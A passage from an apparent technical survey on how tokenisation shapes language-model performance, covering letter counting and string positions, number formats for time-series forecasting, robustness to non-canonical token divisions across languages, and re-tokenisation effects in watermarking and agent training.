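| Which text lies between two character positions? | 0% | 6.75% |

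Simple questions about short strings are thus close to solved, even for models that run on a good workstation. Larger models are also more accurate. With four examples and thinking off, the Qwen3.5 models counted characters correctly 69.8% of the time at 2 billion parameters, 88.0% at 9 billion and 95.8% at 27 billion.

Thinking had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's score on counting characters from 98.0% to 100%, but lowered its score on recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. When the prompt contained no worked examples, though, thinking improved its palindrome score. Gemma4-31B scored almost the same in both modes on most tasks, which Larni and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning added nothing useful. But they also recorded an average of zero thinking tokens for that model, so either the logging failed or the model never did any thinking. If it never did, the comparison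 doesn't test whether thinking helps.

### What causes the errors on longer words

Larni and colleagues argue that tokenisation explains why English words were often harder than random strings. Without thinking or worked examples, the models gave the right length for 97.7% of English words that formed a single token (43 of 44), but only 46.2% of words that took six or more. With thinking, the figures were 100% and 75%. The models were more accurate on random strings than on words in every token-count group that allowed a comparison.

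The fall from 97.7% to 46.2% is weak evidence for this explanation, because words with more tokens are also longer. "Getter" has six letters in one token, while "osphresiology" has 13 in three. A longer word requires more counting however the tokeniser divides it, and it is usually rarer too. The comparison with random strings in the same group is similarly flawed, as those strings may have been easier just because they were shorter. English words averaged 3.169 characters per token and random strings 1.892, so four tokens hold about 13 letters of an English word but only about eight of a random string.

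Comparing words with random strings of equal length is more informative because it rules out length as an explanation for the overall difference. It also counts against unfamiliarity, which should have made the random strings harder. At the average rates, a ten-letter random string takes about 5.4 tokens and a ten-letter word about 3.4. The random strings were therefore easier despite having more tokens, whereas English words with more tokens were harder than those with fewer. A high token count alone can't explain both results. The number of letters per token is a better candidate, and it would fit mistakes such as counting 11 letters in "undeclared", which is split into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

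Even so, random strings differ from words in other ways. They have no meaning, and a model may be more inclined to treat them letter by letter. Larni and colleagues also found a statistically significant gap in only 25 of their 197 comparisons between words and random strings across models, tasks and settings, after correcting for the number of tests. Random strings were easier in 23 of these, and English words were easier in two. In many of the other comparisons, both scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap.

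*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), a larger study of older models, controlled word length more tightly. It sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, with each length equally represented, and tested seven models from the time of GPT-4o. When the models counted a given letter, correctness had an average correlation of −0.31 with the true count, −0.21 with the length of the word and only −0.05 with the number of tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Uzan and Pinter conclude that tokenisation matters less for counting than many people assume.

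But the number of tokens may combine two opposite effects. Longer words have more tokens and are harder, so the number of tokens should have a clear negative correlation with accuracy. If the correlation is close to zero, then among words of the same length, those split into more tokens are probably no harder, and perhaps easier, because each token hides fewer letters. The correlation of −0.14 between accuracy and the average number of characters per token is consistent with this, though longer words also tend to have longer tokens.

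The cleanest test keeps the string the same and changes only how it is divided. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting the string into single characters improved results on some letter tasks. Together with the experiment by Rabe and colleagues, this makes it likely that models make some counting errors because letters are hidden inside tokens. How much of the fall from 97.7% to 46.2% this explains is unknown.

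### Positions, and a separator that disappears

Finding a letter's position, which depends on the lengths of all the earlier tokens, is harder than counting how often the letter appears. In Uzan and Pinter's tests, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.5% of the time but found the position of its first occurrence only 64.7% of the time. The averages for all seven models were 77.3% and 43.6%. Tokenisation had a clearer effect on finding positions than on counting. GPT-4o's accuracy in finding positions was most closely related to the length of the token containing the letter, and it made more errors when that token was longer (a correlation of about −0.25).

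The task becomes extremely difficult over a whole page of text. The hardest task in SyntaxBench gives the model a text of 200 to 500 words and two positions, and asks for the exact characters between them. With four worked examples, the best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 27 times in 400 (6.75% in the table). No other model exceeded 0.5%. About a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's attempts ended without a valid answer, but its score is below 9% even without these.

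Strict scoring and tight output limits make the scores look especially low. An answer that starts one character too late counts as completely wrong, so the results don't show how close the models came. The English texts averaged 2,128 characters and the random ones 3,593, while a model could write at most 2,048 tokens without thinking and 8,192 with it. Numbering the text takes two or three tokens per character, so a model that tried this would often have run out of space. Larni and colleagues did not test the largest models, which might do better, particularly with a higher limit.

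Computer code depends on exact positions and matches, so small errors of this kind can change what a program does. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, studied a language model trained to simulate Python programs by predicting the value of each variable after every line. The model predicted the output correctly for 85.0% of 800 short programs. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers.

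One failure involved splitting the string "a-.-.b" wherever the separator "-." occurs. The separator occurs twice in a row, so the correct result is "a", an empty string and "b". The model predicted "a", "-" and "b". On its own, "-." is a single token, number 14863. Inside "a-.-.b", however, the tokeniser merges the characters differently and produces these five tokens:

| Token number | 64 | 12 | 12898 | 13 | 65 |
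|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | a | - | .- | . | b |

The separator's token, 14863, does not appear in the tokenised string, so a model cannot split the string by searching for that token. The first separator is spread over tokens 12 and 12898, and the second over 12898 and 13. To split the string correctly, the model has to treat token 12898 as a full stop that ends the first separator and a hyphen that begins the second.

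Rahmani also compared chains of operations on different kinds of data. The model got every five-operation chain right on numbers, lists and other non-string types, with ten examples of each type. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two operations to 25% for five. Individual string operations had averaged 95.3%, so five in a row should succeed about 79% of the time if errors were independent. Chaining string operations evidently makes each one harder.

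Rahmani attributes this to tokens that change with every operation. That is plausible, but some string operations also lengthen the text by repeating it or inserting separators, while many operations on other types are as simple as doubling a number. Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs to show intermediate steps, sometimes by going through a string one character at a time. Accuracy on the five-step string chains rose only from 25% to 28%. If hidden characters were the main problem, the gain would probably have been larger, although the longer programs also gave the model more chances to make mistakes.

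### Leaving the work to a program

One line of code counts letters exactly, so the obvious reply is that nobody should use a language model for it. In Python, `"strawberry".count("r")` returns 3, and `"a-.-.b".split("-.")` returns the three correct pieces. The program works on characters, so the tokeniser doesn't affect the result. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary library functions for edit distances and character positions. This solves the problem if the text is already in a file, the request is explicit, and the model can run code that reads the file.

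But the model has to recognise that it needs the program. It can produce a wrong count as easily as a right one, and GPT-5.5 admitted its mistake about "cranberry" only after the TechRadar reporter questioned it. The need is even less obvious when the character task is a small part of a larger one. A model reviewing code, for example, may have to work out what a function does with "a-.-.b" even though nobody asked about separators. It could run the function, unless the code depends on a database or service it can't reach.

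The model must also write a program that counts what the user meant. For example, `"STRAWBERRY".count("r")` returns 0, because Python treats capital and small letters as different characters. A user who wanted both counted should get 3.

Finally, the string has to reach the program intact. The model copies the string into the code from tokens, so tokenisation can introduce errors. If the string contains a glitch token that the model completes instead of repeating, so that "ysics" becomes "physics", the program will count the letters of the wrong word without any error message. Models can also miscopy long repetitive strings, even when every token is familiar. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied reliably up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini left out whole blocks, making its copies 50 to 200 items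 short, while Claude repeated some of the content.

Developers can avoid the copying problem by having the model pass the program a reference to the stored text, such as a file name, instead of the text itself. If the model has to retype a string, the surrounding software can compare the copy with the original before it runs anything. Neither measure helps if the model answers without calling the program, so requiring the call is safer for work that depends on exact characters.

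## Forecasting from numbers written as text

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as monthly wine sales or hourly electricity use. Forecasters usually fit a statistical model to the past values of a series, or train a neural network on them. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) instead wrote the past values as text, had GPT-3 or Llama 2 continue it, and took the continuation as the forecast. "Zero-shot" means the model had no training on the series in question. The forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built models, and sometimes better, which suggested that a text model could forecast almost any series. But the results depended on how the numbers were written, and the two models needed different formats.

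### How LLMTime writes a series

The method, called LLMTime, first divides the series by a value chosen so that most of the numbers fall below 1. Suppose 90% of the values in a series are below 200, and the divisor is 200. Then 151, 167 and 267 become 0.755, 0.835 and 1.335. Every number has the same number of decimal places, here three, so LLMTime can drop the decimal point without losing information, leaving 755, 835 and 1335. Dividing by the largest value instead would make every number 1 or less, and numbers in the history would rarely gain a digit. With a few values above 1 in the history, the model can learn that numbers sometimes get longer, and can forecast values higher than any in the history.

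For GPT-3, LLMTime then puts a space between digits and a comma between values, as in "7 5 5 , 8 3 5 , 1 3 3 5". GPT-3's tokeniser turns each digit and the space before it into one token. Llama 2's tokeniser already gives every digit its own token, and spaces would only add tokens that carry no information, so LLMTime leaves them out and writes "755,835,1335".

The model samples perhaps 20 continuations. The median at each time step is the forecast, and the spread shows the uncertainty. Single digits are convenient because each one narrows the range of possible values tenfold. If a model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit, gives "5" a probability of 0.5 after it, and is certain to end the number there, it gives values between 0.75 and 0.76 a probability of 0.3. Dividing by the width of that range, 0.01, gives a probability density of 30, which can be compared with the density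 from an ordinary statistical forecast.

Gruver and colleagues tested LLMTime on 29 datasets from three collections, and it ranked first or second by average absolute error in each collection. Because the models might have memorised well-known datasets, Gruver's team also tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended (traffic in Istanbul, a share price and Turkish electricity use), and it remained competitive. They attribute these results to tendencies learned from text that happen to suit many series. A model that tends to repeat itself will continue "4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6" with 1.0, which is the right forecast for a seasonal pattern, and a model that can add can continue a steady trend.

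### The same spaces help one model and hurt another

Gruver and colleagues forecast a series of Australian wine data with and without spaces between the digits. The spaces improved GPT-3's forecasts and made Llama 2's worse. This is a single dataset, but if spaces helped only by giving a model more tokens to work with, they should have helped Llama 2 as well.

Among models without chat training, those with higher scores on a test of general knowledge also made better forecasts, but GPT-4 forecast clearly worse than GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's tokeniser. Its vocabulary keeps spaces and digits in separate tokens, so there was no easy way to give it an unbroken run of single-digit tokens, and they left out the spaces between digits.

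GPT-3 and GPT-4 also differed in other ways in this comparison. GPT-3's settings were tuned for each series, but GPT-4 used one group of settings for all datasets because OpenAI did not let outsiders see the probabilities needed for tuning. GPT-4 had also been through chat training, which can make a model's stated probabilities less reliable. The chat versions of Llama 2 also forecast worse than the plain versions, even though both use the same tokeniser. Tokenisation may therefore explain some of GPT-4's deficit, but probably not all of it.

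### One number divided four ways

Gruver and colleagues give 42235630 as an example of how unevenly GPT-3 divides a number. The table compares GPT-3's division with three that are more regular.

| Division | Tokens | What each token is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 422, 35, 630 | 100,000; 1,000; 1 |
| Threes from the left | 422, 356, 30 | 100,000; 100; 1 |
| Threes from the right | 42, 235, 630 | 1,000,000; 1,000; 1 |
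| Single digits | 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0 | 10,000,000 down to 1, in steps of ten |

Only the last two rows have regular steps. GPT-3's division is also unpredictable, because its vocabulary includes some three-digit strings and not others, and changing one digit can change where a number is split. Grouping from the left is more predictable, but the tokens' place values shift when a number gains a digit. A series that rises through 998, 999, 1000 and 1001 is split into "998", "999", "100" + "0" and "100" + "1", so the first token falls from 999 to 100 when the series reaches 1000.

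Addition shows why this matters. The sum of 42,235,630 and 61,420,500 is 103,656,130. With threes from the right, the columns line up:

| | Millions | Thousands | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 42 | 235 | 630 |
| Second number | 61 | 420 | 500 |
| Sum of each column | 103 | 655 | 1,130 |
| Answer, after carrying 1 | 103 | 656 | 130 |

When numbers are split into three-digit tokens from the left, a token of their sum may depend on more than one column of tokens. For example, 42235630 and 61420500 are split into 422, 356, 30 and 614, 205, 00. The columns add up to 1036, 561 and 30, but the answer, 103656130, is split into 103, 656 and 130. The 6 at the end of 1036 moves into the second token, and the 1 at the end of 561 moves into the third. This happens because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers added, which shifts all its groups. Single-digit tokens avoid this because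 each digit of the answer still comes from one column and a carry.

GPT-3.5 made this kind of mistake. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse asked it to add numbers of seven to nine digits after showing it eight worked examples. They couldn't choose the tokens directly, so they used commas to force the digits to be grouped from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's rose from 84.4% to 98.9%. Dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well, so the improvement was not due to commas being common in written numbers. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the extra tokens were not the reason either.

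In a larger set of problems, the direction of grouping made little difference when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers added. When the answer had more digits than either number, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right with grouping from the left. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 6 that has to move from one token to the next. The number of carries had no clear effect on accuracy, so the difficulty of the sums does not explain these errors. When GPT-3.5 first copied out the problem with commas, it did almost as well as when the question already had them.

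These percentages come from 2023 models and are out of date. The effect was weaker in a GPT-4 version from June of that year, though it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Also, not every forecast needs exact addition, since a model can continue a repeating pattern by copying.

The change of tokeniser may nevertheless have affected a later test of LLMTime. In *An Evaluation of Standard Statistical Models and LLMs on Time Series Forecasting*, Cao and Wang (2024) ran LLMTime on a version of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 model they would otherwise have used. They compared it with ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts each value from earlier values and errors. ARIMA did better on a collection of eight datasets that Gruver and colleagues had also used. It also did better on an artificial signal made of two waves and random noise, at all four noise levels. LLMTime did worst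 on series that combined a trend with a repeating pattern.

Cao and Wang conclude that the method's forecasting ability is much less general than its inventors suggested. That may be right, but they describe the format with spaces, which suited GPT-3. Gruver and colleagues dropped the spaces for GPT-4, which has the same tokeniser as GPT-3.5. If Cao and Wang kept the spaces for GPT-3.5, the mismatch with the tokeniser may have caused some of the errors.

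### Forecasters with the language model taken out

Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) raised a different challenge in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*. They studied three forecasting systems, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, that use GPT-2 or Llama as one component. A trained layer converts the measurements directly into vectors the language model can process, and another converts the model's output into a forecast. The measurements never pass through a text tokeniser, so neither spaces nor digit grouping affects the forecasts.

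Tan and colleagues built three simpler versions of each system. In one they removed the language model, and in the other two they replaced it with a small network component trained from scratch with the rest of the system. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, one of the three versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

These counts make the language models look slightly worse than they were, because each comparison set the original against three simpler versions. If all four versions were equally good, the original would come out best about six or seven times in 26. OneFitsAll came out best seven times, so its language model made no visible difference, while those in CALF and Time-LLM may have made the forecasts somewhat worse. Many of the gaps in accuracy were tiny, but the difference in training time was large. On one weather dataset, Time-LLM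 took 3,003 minutes to train, and the version without a language model took about two.

Two more experiments support this conclusion. CALF did at least as well when its language model started from random weights instead of weights learned from text. Tan and colleagues also shuffled the past values, which should hurt any forecaster that uses their order. On hourly data from electricity transformers, shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 51.8% and that of the version without a language model by 56.0%. Both systems therefore used the order, but the language model did not make Time-LLM better at using it.

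According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the evidence on what language models add to such systems is mixed, and removing one is a poor test if the scaling or tuning changes too. Tan and colleagues kept the other parts the same, so their results are good evidence about these three systems. They are not evidence about LLMTime, where the language model is the whole forecaster and reads the numbers as text. Removing the input, rather than the language model, would test whether a forecast depends on the data at all.

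### Formatting in 2025

Researchers who prompt models with numbers still adjust the format to the tokeniser. Yang (2025), in *TOKON*, worked with GPT-4o-mini, which has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. Written as usual, 1023.37 takes four tokens ("102", "3", "." and "37"). TOKON converts every value into one of the thousand single-token numbers:

new value = 499.5 + T × (old value − average) ÷ standard deviation

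The conversion rounds each result to the nearest whole number and cuts off anything outside the range. T sets how widely the converted values spread, and Yang chose it by trying different settings on 100 series. For a dataset of household electric current, the average was 4.98, the standard deviation 4.99 and T 24.57. A reading of 10 becomes 499.5 + 24.57 × 5.02 ÷ 4.99, or about 524. The conversion loses some detail, since each step of 1 in the converted values covers about 0.2 in the original values.

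On this dataset, TOKON lowered the forecasting error by 7.7% with a plain prompt and by up to 18.6% with prompts that asked for careful reasoning. Having one token per value may explain the improvement, but the conversion also rounds the data and puts it on a scale that Yang had tuned for this model. One could separate these effects by comparing TOKON with an equally coarse scale whose values take two tokens each.

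Madarasingha, Sohrabi and Tari (2025), in *Univariate to Multivariate*, also rescale the data and keep at most two decimals. They shift all values above zero because a minus sign would use an extra token. They say that Llama splits "3.75" into "3", ".", "7" and "5", while GPT-4o-mini splits it into "3", "." and "75". This is true of Llama 2, but they also tested Llama 3.2, and the Llama 3 models group digits in threes. Advice about "Llama" can therefore go out of date when a new version keeps the name but changes the tokeniser. With GPT-4o-mini, their system had an average squared error 26.8% lower than the methods they compared it with. The system also splits each series into slow and fast movements and corrects the slow part with a small trained network, so the improvement can't be attributed to the number format alone.

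Neither study tested the largest models, and it is unclear how much those models still gain from special formats. Their overall forecasting performance is better documented.

### How current models compare

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT-Eval-CTX*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 the past values of 10,000 series and asked for the next 30 to 900 values. They compared the forecasts with those of time-series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of number series and take the measurements as numbers, not text. The table gives each method's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, so that next Monday gets last Monday's value. Lower is better.

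| Method | Short forecasts | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 (best time-series model) | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Toto-2 (weakest of four) | 0.765 | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

Both language models did worse than all four time-series models, and on medium and long forecasts they also did worse than repeating the last cycle. Liu and colleagues kept only series that leading time-series models forecast badly. This should have favoured the language models over the time-series models, but it also means the results may not hold for easier series.

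Part of the problem was that the models miscounted. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the requested number of values in only about 40% of its medium and long forecasts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in about 2%. Liu and colleagues cut off extra values or filled in missing ones, so the scores reflect errors in both forecasting and length. In Dai and Fan's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol could reliably count only up to about 95 identical items, so it is not surprising that it miscounts a list of several hundred numbers.

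The language models were much better at using information about the future. When Liu and colleagues added a structured description of what would happen, taken from the real outcome, GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 40.7%. In the best system, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code to edit a time-series model's forecast. With the same description, this system's error was 12% lower than when GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out the numbers itself, and every forecast had the right length.

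*STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro with ARIMA, a simple statistical method, and Chronos-2, a time-series model, on two groups of five datasets. Gemini's average error was lower than ARIMA's in both groups, although it beat ARIMA on only four of the ten datasets. Chronos-2 had a lower average error than either in both groups. Ahamed and colleagues argue that text tokenisers break up numbers and make them harder to use. Their comparison can't confirm this, since Chronos-2 also differs from Gemini in its training data and design.

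Models built for time series also have limits. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tested six of these models, rather than the chatbots its title might suggest, on monthly economic data. Only three could compete with a simple formula that predicts each series from its own past values, and the models sometimes produced wildly unreasonable forecasts.

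Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for language models in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They gave language models and curve-fitting programs the first 20% of each training curve, which tracked an AI model's error or reward, and had them predict eight later points. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth error curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.62. On noisy reward curves, the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13.

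The language models also saw each training run's settings, a description of it and some of its code. On the reward curves, this text accounted for about a third of the strongest model's lead. It gave no consistent benefit on the smooth curves, so the models must have relied mainly on the numbers there. But the smooth curves were easy to write as text, because Zhao and colleagues had averaged the data into ten values and a model had to forecast only eight points, far fewer than the hundreds in a long forecast. These results show that current models can read a short, tidy series of numbers and extend it well, but they are weak evidence about how models would handle a long one.

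LLMTime doesn't train the language model, but someone still has to choose the scale, the number of decimals and the spacing, and the spacing that improved GPT-3's forecasts worsened Llama 2's. When a user switches models, the same prompt can turn into quite different tokens. Holding back the latest part of a series and forecasting it in two or three formats would reveal such a problem. Comparing those forecasts with a seasonal naive forecast of the same values would show whether the language model is worth using at all.

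## The same text divided into different tokens

A typo or a new format for a forecaster's numbers changes both the text and its tokens, so it is hard to tell which change affected the result. Researchers who run an open model can bypass the tokeniser and supply token numbers directly. They can then keep every character of a prompt and change only where one token ends and the next begins. Models trained only on canonical sequences, the ones the tokeniser normally produces, mostly still work on ordinary English questions divided in these unfamiliar ways.

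### Twenty benchmarks in unfamiliar pieces

Zheng and colleagues divided the prompts of 20 benchmarks into different tokens for three instruction-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered subjects such as school science, trivia, mathematics and reading comprehension. In one version, a program replaced each canonical token with a randomly chosen sequence of vocabulary entries that spelled the same text. In the other, it split the whole prompt into single characters.

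The program gives every possible division of a token the same chance. Suppose the vocabulary contains "cat", "at", "c", "a" and "t". The token "cat" can then stay whole, become "c" + "at", or become "c" + "a" + "t". The program counts the ways to finish after each possible first piece, one after "cat" and two after "c". It therefore starts with "c" two times in three, and each of the three divisions has a probability of one third. If it chose evenly between the two first pieces, the word would stay whole half the time. The program only divides existing tokens, so it never creates one that spans two of them.

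The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The often-quoted 93.4% comes from the best of the three models. The models that scored higher on normally tokenised text also kept more of their scores when the text was divided differently, which suggests that stronger models tolerate unusual tokenisation better. Scores generally fell further as the tokens became smaller.

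Percentages like these are inflated on multiple-choice tests, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, each question has two options, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.4% to 55.6% under random division, keeping 77% of its score but only a quarter of its lead over guessing. Accounting for guessing matters less where the loss is small. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options, the same model fell from 71.7% to 68.0%, keeping 95% of its score and 92% of its lead.

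### Where the tolerance comes from

Models learn late in training to answer such prompts fluently. Zheng and colleagues gave prompts split into single-character tokens to base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The replies were close to gibberish. One base model, asked for a recipe, began "I aam glade tio hear", so it had apparently recognised that someone was addressing it. At best, 32% of the words in the base models' replies were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came in the next stage of training, when the models learned from examples of instructions and good replies.

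Zheng and colleagues repeated this stage on a small Llama model and varied the training examples. The share of common words was 79% with the usual markers between instruction and reply, and 7% without any markers. It was 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the instructions and replies with ordinary passages cut in two. The model apparently needs to learn that the reply is a separate piece of writing whose style need not match the prompt.

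Their explanation is that models treat re-divided text as badly misspelt. A base model continues in the same style, while an instruction-trained model has learned to reply in good English however the question is written. Two tests on Llama-3.1-8B support this. The base and instruction-trained versions repeated a word split into single characters with 90.8% and 92.0% accuracy. But when they had to choose between a correctly spelt word split this way and a real misspelling in normal tokens, they identified the misspelling only 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

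If this is right, the training that makes models tolerant of unfamiliar tokenisations also makes the problem harder to notice. Anyone would notice the base model's gibberish, but users can't tell from the finished model's fluent reply whether its input was tokenised in a familiar way.

### Unequal tolerance across languages

Almost all of this evidence is in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three models on six benchmarks in up to 27 languages. They define tokenisation invariance as follows. Let *t₁* and *t₂* be any two token sequences that decode to the same text, and let *f* be the model's output. The model is invariant if *f(t₁)* ≈ *f(t₂)*. In practice they measured how much of its normal score each model lost. The average losses were:

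| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B lost about twice as much here as in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, although the benchmarks and the method of sampling divisions differed. Larger models lost somewhat less. On questions about a passage, the loss under random division was 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

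Re-divided prompts usually have more tokens, and the extra length could itself cause errors. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore also tested divisions of almost the same length as the canonical one, using translated school science questions. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B, with divisions up to 5% longer:

| Language | Script | Canonical | Re-divided | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 80.9% | 81.3% | +0.4 |
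| English | Latin | 88.0% | 87.9% | −0.1 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 82.9% | 81.1% | −1.8 |
| Ukrainian | Cyrillic | 78.6% | 75.8% | −2.8 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 66.9% | 62.5% | −4.4 |
| Basque | Latin | 45.6% | 41.1% | −4.5 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | −5.3 |
| Hungarian | Latin | 78.9% | 71.1% | −7.8 |

With about 1,000 questions per language, a difference of a point or two may be chance, but the losses in Hungarian and Arabic are too large to be chance. Script alone doesn't explain them, because Hungarian uses the same alphabet as English and French. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words normally take more tokens. They did not separate this from other possible causes, such as how much training text each language had.

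They conclude correctly that length cannot explain the whole loss. But the average loss fell by more than half, from 6.5 points when the length could vary freely to 2.8 points in this test. Divisions of similar length probably also leave more of the original tokens intact, so it remains unclear how much of the damage comes from length.

A small loss can also mean that there were few other ways to divide the text. Qwen3's tokeniser already splits Gujarati into pieces close to single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible divisions, compared with about 10⁶⁰ for Gemma's tokeniser. Qwen3-8B lost 1.7 points on Gujarati questions and Gemma-3-12B lost 4.2, but this doesn't show that Qwen is more tolerant of unfamiliar divisions.

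Ghosh and Jyothi propose further training on several divisions of the same text as a remedy. Their best version used 30 copies of each of 1,116 English questions, most of them re-divided. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over all languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on randomly divided text. Because both scores rose by similar amounts, the model became no more tolerant of random division, and its relative loss went from 8.5% to 8.6%. Re-dividing the copies did avoid the larger loss of 9.4% that came from training on 30 identical copies.

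### Decoding text and encoding it again

Text that someone types into a chatbot normally reaches the model in canonical form. Other divisions can arise when developers shrink or replace a tokeniser after training, and also when a model generates text. At each step the model can generate any token in the vocabulary, so it may divide the text differently from the tokeniser. With the toy vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", a model could generate "lo" (token 12) and then "w" (token 2). These decode to "low", which the tokeniser encodes as token 13.

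Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of " no" + "body", which becomes the single token " nobody" when the text is tokenised again. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training AI agents, a model generates "having" as "h" + "aving", but tokenising the text again produces "hav" + "ing".

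Such changes are rare for any one token but common in a whole text. If each token changes independently with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* tokens changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2% and *n* = 200, this is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so about one text in three will have at least one change. Yan and Murawaki generated 1,000 texts of 200 tokens with Llama 2 7B and found a change in 33.6% of them. The table applies this calculation to the exact rates they measured and compares the results with what they observed.

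| Model | Tokens written | Tokens that changed | Texts with a change, calculated | Texts with a change, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (English) | 50 | 0.204% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2 7B (English) | 100 | 0.215% | 19.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 7B (English) | 200 | 0.228% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B (English) | 400 | 0.223% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Swallow 7B (Japanese) | 200 | 0.157% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
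| Qwen2.5 7B (Chinese) | 200 | 0.400% | 55.1% | 39.4% |

The calculation is always too high, probably because changes come in clusters. For instance, when " no" + "body" becomes " nobody", the measured rate includes three changed tokens, two old and one new. The close match for Llama 2 is therefore partly luck. Some of its changes also involved markers for the beginning or end of a text rather than words.

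The rate also depends on the model and the task. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) checked four models on arithmetic problems, many with very short answers. At most 5.2% of the outputs and 0.08% of the tokens changed in any setting.

When the same text is divided into different tokens, a reader sees no difference, but software that relies on the tokens can fail. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) hides an identifying code in generated text, one bit per token. If re-encoding adds or removes a single token, every later bit moves out of place. The method prevents this by decoding and re-encoding the text after each new token, and choosing a different token if the token count has changed. The check adds about 1.2% to the time Llama 2 7B takes to generate the text.

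An AI agent works in many steps, and the software around it often sends the model's earlier output back as text. The model can then receive its own words split into different tokens from the ones it generated. During training, the training program may therefore adjust the model for tokens it never chose. *Agent Lightning v1.0* restores the original tokens wherever the text matches, and *ProRL Agent* (2026), another training system, passes token IDs between its components instead of text.

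It is unclear how much such changes harm training. When Dong and Qin split about one token in 25, a single training step changed about half as much as it would have with a different batch of examples. But they split at least 50 times as many tokens as they found altered in practice. In 14 of 18 pairs of longer training runs, the model trained on the original tokens did better than the one trained with one token in ten split, though the average difference could have been due to chance.

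### Replacing a word with itself

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) argue in *Say Anything but This* that alternative token sequences also mislead models while they carry out a task. They took news articles of 100 to 600 words, put square brackets around 5% of the words (excluding common ones such as "the"), and told 11 open models to replace only those words. The models ranged from 270 million to 30 billion parameters and together made more than 11,000 attempts.

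Sometimes a model returned the same word in different tokens. For example, "unbelievable" went in as one token and came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit, and suggest that the model mistakes the new tokens for a new word. They found phantom edits in all four model families, and larger models were not reliably better. They call the rate "non-trivial" but give no overall figure. When they blocked the tokens responsible, phantom edits fell to about 0–5% of attempts, depending on the model, and most models also replaced more words.

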